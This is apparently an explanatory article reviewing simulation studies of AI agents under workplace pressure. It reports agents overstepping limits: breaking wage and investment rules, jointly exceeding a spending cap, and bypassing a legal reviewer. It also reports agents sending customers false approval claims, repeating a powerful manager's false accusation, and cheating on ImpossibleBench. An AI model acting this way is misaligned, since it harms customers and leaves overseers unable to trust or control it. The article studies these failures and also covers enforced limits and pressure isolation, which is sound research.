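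The models' behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. GPT-5.4 never paid an illegal wage in one, but in another it broke the investment limit in every action of the last 20 rounds. In a third, set on an online platform, seven of the eight models behaved the same whether the target rose or stayed fixed.

Ling and colleagues stress that compliance collapsed suddenly, not gradually. But they raised the target in large steps, so one would expect a sudden change. Their simulations cannot show whether compliance would decline gradually if a company tightened its targets a little each month.

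### Five agents and a spending cap

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, studied rules that agents can break together even when no single agent appears to break them. In one simulation, five customer-service agents dealt in turn with the same customer, who kept asking for compensation without mentioning earlier payments. Each agent could pay up to $20 without approval, but company policy capped the total at $40 per customer per quarter. The policy was in a staff handbook that agents had to search for, and no software enforced it.

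The agents had reasons to skip verification. Each verification step took six simulated minutes, and the time target for each request was between six and ten minutes. A large enough payment also raised the customer satisfaction score by two points, while paying nothing lowered it by one.

The researchers ran ten models three times each under milder pressure and three times each under stronger pressure.

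| | Milder pressure | Stronger pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that exceeded the cap | 22 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Average total paid to the customer | $62.83 | $71.96 |
| Requests handled on time | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Warnings from managers | 0 | 139 |

Of the 60 runs, 48 exceeded the cap. Ma and colleagues report 47 as their main figure because they count only the runs in which several agents' permitted payments together exceeded it. Under stronger pressure, the agents paid more and checked the payment history less often, but they were no more punctual.

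Most of the agents probably skipped checking the cap, rather than weighing it against their targets and deciding to overspend. In 69% of the 48 runs, the agent whose payment broke the cap could already see how much the customer had received. But only about one in eight had searched the policy, and only one agent acknowledged the cap.

### Three changes at once

The experiment can't show whether warnings from managers make agents overspend, because the stronger version changed three things at once. It added a sentence about performance pressure to the instructions, showed consequences on the agents' dashboard, and sent warnings.

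By Ma and colleagues' main measure, violations rose from 21 runs to 26, or by 16.7 percentage points. If the effects of the three changes simply add up, then

wording + consequences + warnings = 16.7

Many combinations of numbers satisfy this equation. Here are three invented ones.

| Wording | Consequences | Warnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| 20 | −10 | 6.7 | 16.7 |

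If a company stopped sending warnings, the increase in the top row would disappear, but the increase in the middle row would stay the same. Agents in the bottom row are more careful when shown consequences, so removing these would make them less careful.

Researchers would need to run all eight combinations of the three changes to separate their effects. With 30 runs of each combination, they could compare 120 runs with warnings against 120 without, and the other two changes would be equally common in both groups.

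The number of warnings also seems to have depended on how punctual the agents were. There were 30 runs with five requests each, so a punctuality rate of 7.3% means that 139 of the 150 requests were late, the same as the number of warnings. A more punctual agent would apparently have received fewer warnings, so different models may have faced different amounts of pressure.

Both versions put the agents under pressure, because the milder one kept the time targets and the satisfaction scores. The 16.7-point difference therefore measures the effect of adding more pressure. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 30.0 points. Some models broke the cap in every run of both versions, so their rates could not rise.

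### Changing only the deadline

Ma and colleagues ran a more controlled test in another simulation, where a coordinating agent chose one of three reviewers for a contract due in 12 hours. The contract's data storage clause looked ordinary but broke company policy. Only the legal reviewer could read that policy, and it estimated that it would need several days. The coordinator bypassed the legal reviewer in 23 of 30 runs, but in only 6 of 30 when the researchers relaxed the deadline in its instructions and changed nothing else.

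The legal reviewer found the faulty clause in 84.1% of its reviews, compared with 35.4% for the general analyst, which the coordinator gave most of the work. This is the best evidence here that a deadline alone can lead an agent to choose a weaker check. However, it comes from a single contract, and the coordinator did not break an explicit rule. Its instructions made the deadline its main measure of success, so it arguably followed them.

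Comparisons of false claims also need to account for how much work the agents finished. In a third simulation, agents prepared an email to a customer about a discount that nobody had approved. False claims of approval or submission reached the customer in 9 of 30 runs with time pressure and 5 of 30 without it. But the agents also sent fewer emails without time pressure, 13 instead of 21, so the share containing a false claim hardly changed, from 43% to 38%. The researchers had also removed urgent language from the meeting notes in the runs without time pressure, so even this small difference can't be attributed to the deadline alone.

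### Recognisable tests, older models and AI judges

A model may recognise an artificial scenario as a test. The experiment then understates the risk if the model behaves better than usual, and overstates it if the model treats the harm as fictional and plays along. Similarly, the engineering students who ran a simulated chemical plant knew that nobody would be hurt.

The results above don't show which effect is larger. The scenarios with a tool labelled as forbidden and increasingly urgent messages are probably the easiest to recognise as tests. But agents also broke rules in the investment and customer-service jobs, which look more like ordinary office work, so playing along with an obvious test is unlikely to explain all the rule-breaking.

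The age of the models is a more serious limit for some studies than for others.

| Study | Some of the models tested | How the researchers identified violations |
|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | Which tool the agent used |
| Jiang and Tang | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | AI checker |
| Ling and colleagues | GPT-5.4, GLM-5 | Mostly fixed limits, with an AI judge for some wording |
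| Ma and colleagues, spending cap | GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 | Payment records |

None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, and only Sehwag and colleagues tested a Claude model. Newer models may do better, but the evidence doesn't show a steady improvement. In one of Ma and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5.6 Terra exceeded the spending cap in 2 of 6 runs, while GPT-5.5 exceeded it in all 6. But GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5.6 Terra at protecting confidential records in another simulation, and no model was the safest in all five of the simulations.

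Jiang and Tang's results depend most on AI judges, whereas payment records and tool choices don't need that kind of interpretation. GPT-4o gave its own reasoning the highest justification score, but it may be better at recognising arguments in its own style. Jiang and Tang compared its scores with human ratings only on a small sample. Ling and colleagues compared their judge with people on 92 decisions and found 89.1% agreement, which fell to 77.1% for misleading understatement. The judge tended to miss violations of that kind, so their true rate may be higher than reported.

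### People and agents, pressure by pressure

People and AI agents can respond to pressure in the same way for different reasons, so a remedy that removes the cause in people may have no effect on an agent.

| Pressure | Why it affects people | What agents did | Is the cause shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A target that a rule blocks | They want the result | Broke the rule once no legal action met the target | Probably |
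| A deadline | Lost pay, a reprimand or a wish to finish | Chose a faster but weaker reviewer | In part |
| Possible punishment | Fear for a job or reputation | Investigated less when a powerful person made a claim | Resemblance only |
| Long work | Fatigue | Kept fewer rules over more than 50 steps | Resemblance only |
| A run of harmless shortcuts | The danger seems smaller | Not tested | Unknown |

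The strongest parallel between human workers and AI agents is that both can have a goal they can reach only by dropping a requirement. A Daihatsu tester with no spare car was in this position, and so is an agent with an illegal wage target. This conflict can arise without fear or pay. The tester had his own reasons for pursuing his goal, while agents pursue goals because developers train them to complete tasks.

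An AI agent can treat a stated deadline as part of the job, even though it has no wages to lose. People may hurry because lateness costs them money, but they also hurry for other reasons. Members of one surgical team hurried because they admired speed, even though the hospital gained nothing from the extra operations.

Ma and colleagues tested how a reporter's power to punish affects an agent reviewing the report. The reporter blamed a service failure on an outside supplier, although the company's records showed an internal cause. The reviewing agent publicly repeated the false accusation in 1.7% of runs when the reporter was an intern, and in 20.0% when the reporter was a vice-president who controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings. In a follow-up of 48 runs, control over staffing and ratings raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, though this increase could still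 be due to chance. The title alone did not raise the error rate.

The agents mostly never found out the truth, and they almost never published something they had privately concluded was false. They opened no evidence in 26 of 120 runs with the powerful vice-president, compared with 3 of 120 with the intern. The simulation also attached a "career risk" score to opening restricted records when the reporter had power, so an agent that avoided those records may have been responding to the score rather than to anything like fear.

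The parallel with human fatigue is even weaker. Caregivers washed their hands less towards the end of a shift, and in an early experiment by Jiang and Tang, agents planning travel kept to fewer constraints when the task ran beyond 50 steps without any correction. But an AI model does not tire. A more likely explanation is that early instructions get lost among everything the model has read since, in which case repeating the rules might help but rest would not.

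Models learn from human writing, so they may also imitate how people behave under pressure. None of these experiments tests this. Jiang and Tang describe pressure as a feature of the agent's situation, not a psychological state.

Setting targets that can be met within the rules should therefore help both people and agents, because neither would have to choose between the target and the rules. A promise not to punish errors can relieve a nurse's fear, but for an agent it is just more text in the instructions, and researchers would have to test whether it changes the agent's behavior.

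### Limits that software enforces

An agent cannot break a spending cap if the payment system blocks any payment that would exceed it. Ma and colleagues added such a check, which compared each payment with everything the customer had already received that quarter. In 20 new runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, no customer's quarterly total went over $40. The check works whether an agent would otherwise overspend because of pressure, ignorance or poor memory.

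When the finance agent rejected a payment, another agent sometimes still made it under its own $20 allowance. The software allowed this because the total stayed within the cap. The designers would have to add another check to enforce the finance agent's rejections.

Software can also block too much. In the contract simulation, the researchers stopped agents from approving a contract without evidence of a proper legal review. All 20 test contracts then went to a person, which was correct because all 20 had faults. A system that blocked every contract would have scored just as well, so the test needed some sound contracts too.

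Enforced limits work well for rules that a computer can check, such as a maximum payment or a minimum wage, but are less useful for rules such as reviewing a contract carefully. The simplest limit on a dangerous tool is not to give it to the agent. The forbidden tools in Sehwag and colleagues' tasks were useful for testing, but a company that relies on a written warning against using a tool lets the model decide whether to use it.

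### Keeping pressure away from the planner

Jiang and Tang tried to remove the pressure instead. Their method, pressure isolation, splits the system into one part that plans the work and another that carries it out. The planner does not receive urgent messages or information about repeated tool failures.

| Rules kept under high pressure | Ordinary agent | With pressure isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.8% | 55.8% |
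| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.8% | 35.4% |

The gain was substantial for Gemini 2.5 Pro and small for the other two. All three still followed fewer rules under high pressure than under low pressure. Under low pressure, Qwen3-32B followed fewer rules with isolation than without it (40.1% versus 45.8%), so isolation may have drawbacks. A simpler check, in which a second system compared the plan with the rules before the agent acted, improved results by only 3.2% in preliminary tests.

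Isolation is hard to apply fully because some of the pressure is also information the agent needs. A travel planner needs the customer's 9 a.m. arrival deadline and a list of the trains that miss it, but it doesn't need to be told that the customer is furious. Designers could pass on the facts and filter out the pleading and threats, though Jiang and Tang did not test this separately.

Even an agent that plans calmly will get stuck if no permitted method can complete the task, so it also needs an acceptable way to stop. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated far less on large projects when it could flag a faulty task for a person. An employer can give agents the same option by counting a well-explained refusal as a completed task and having someone available to change the target.
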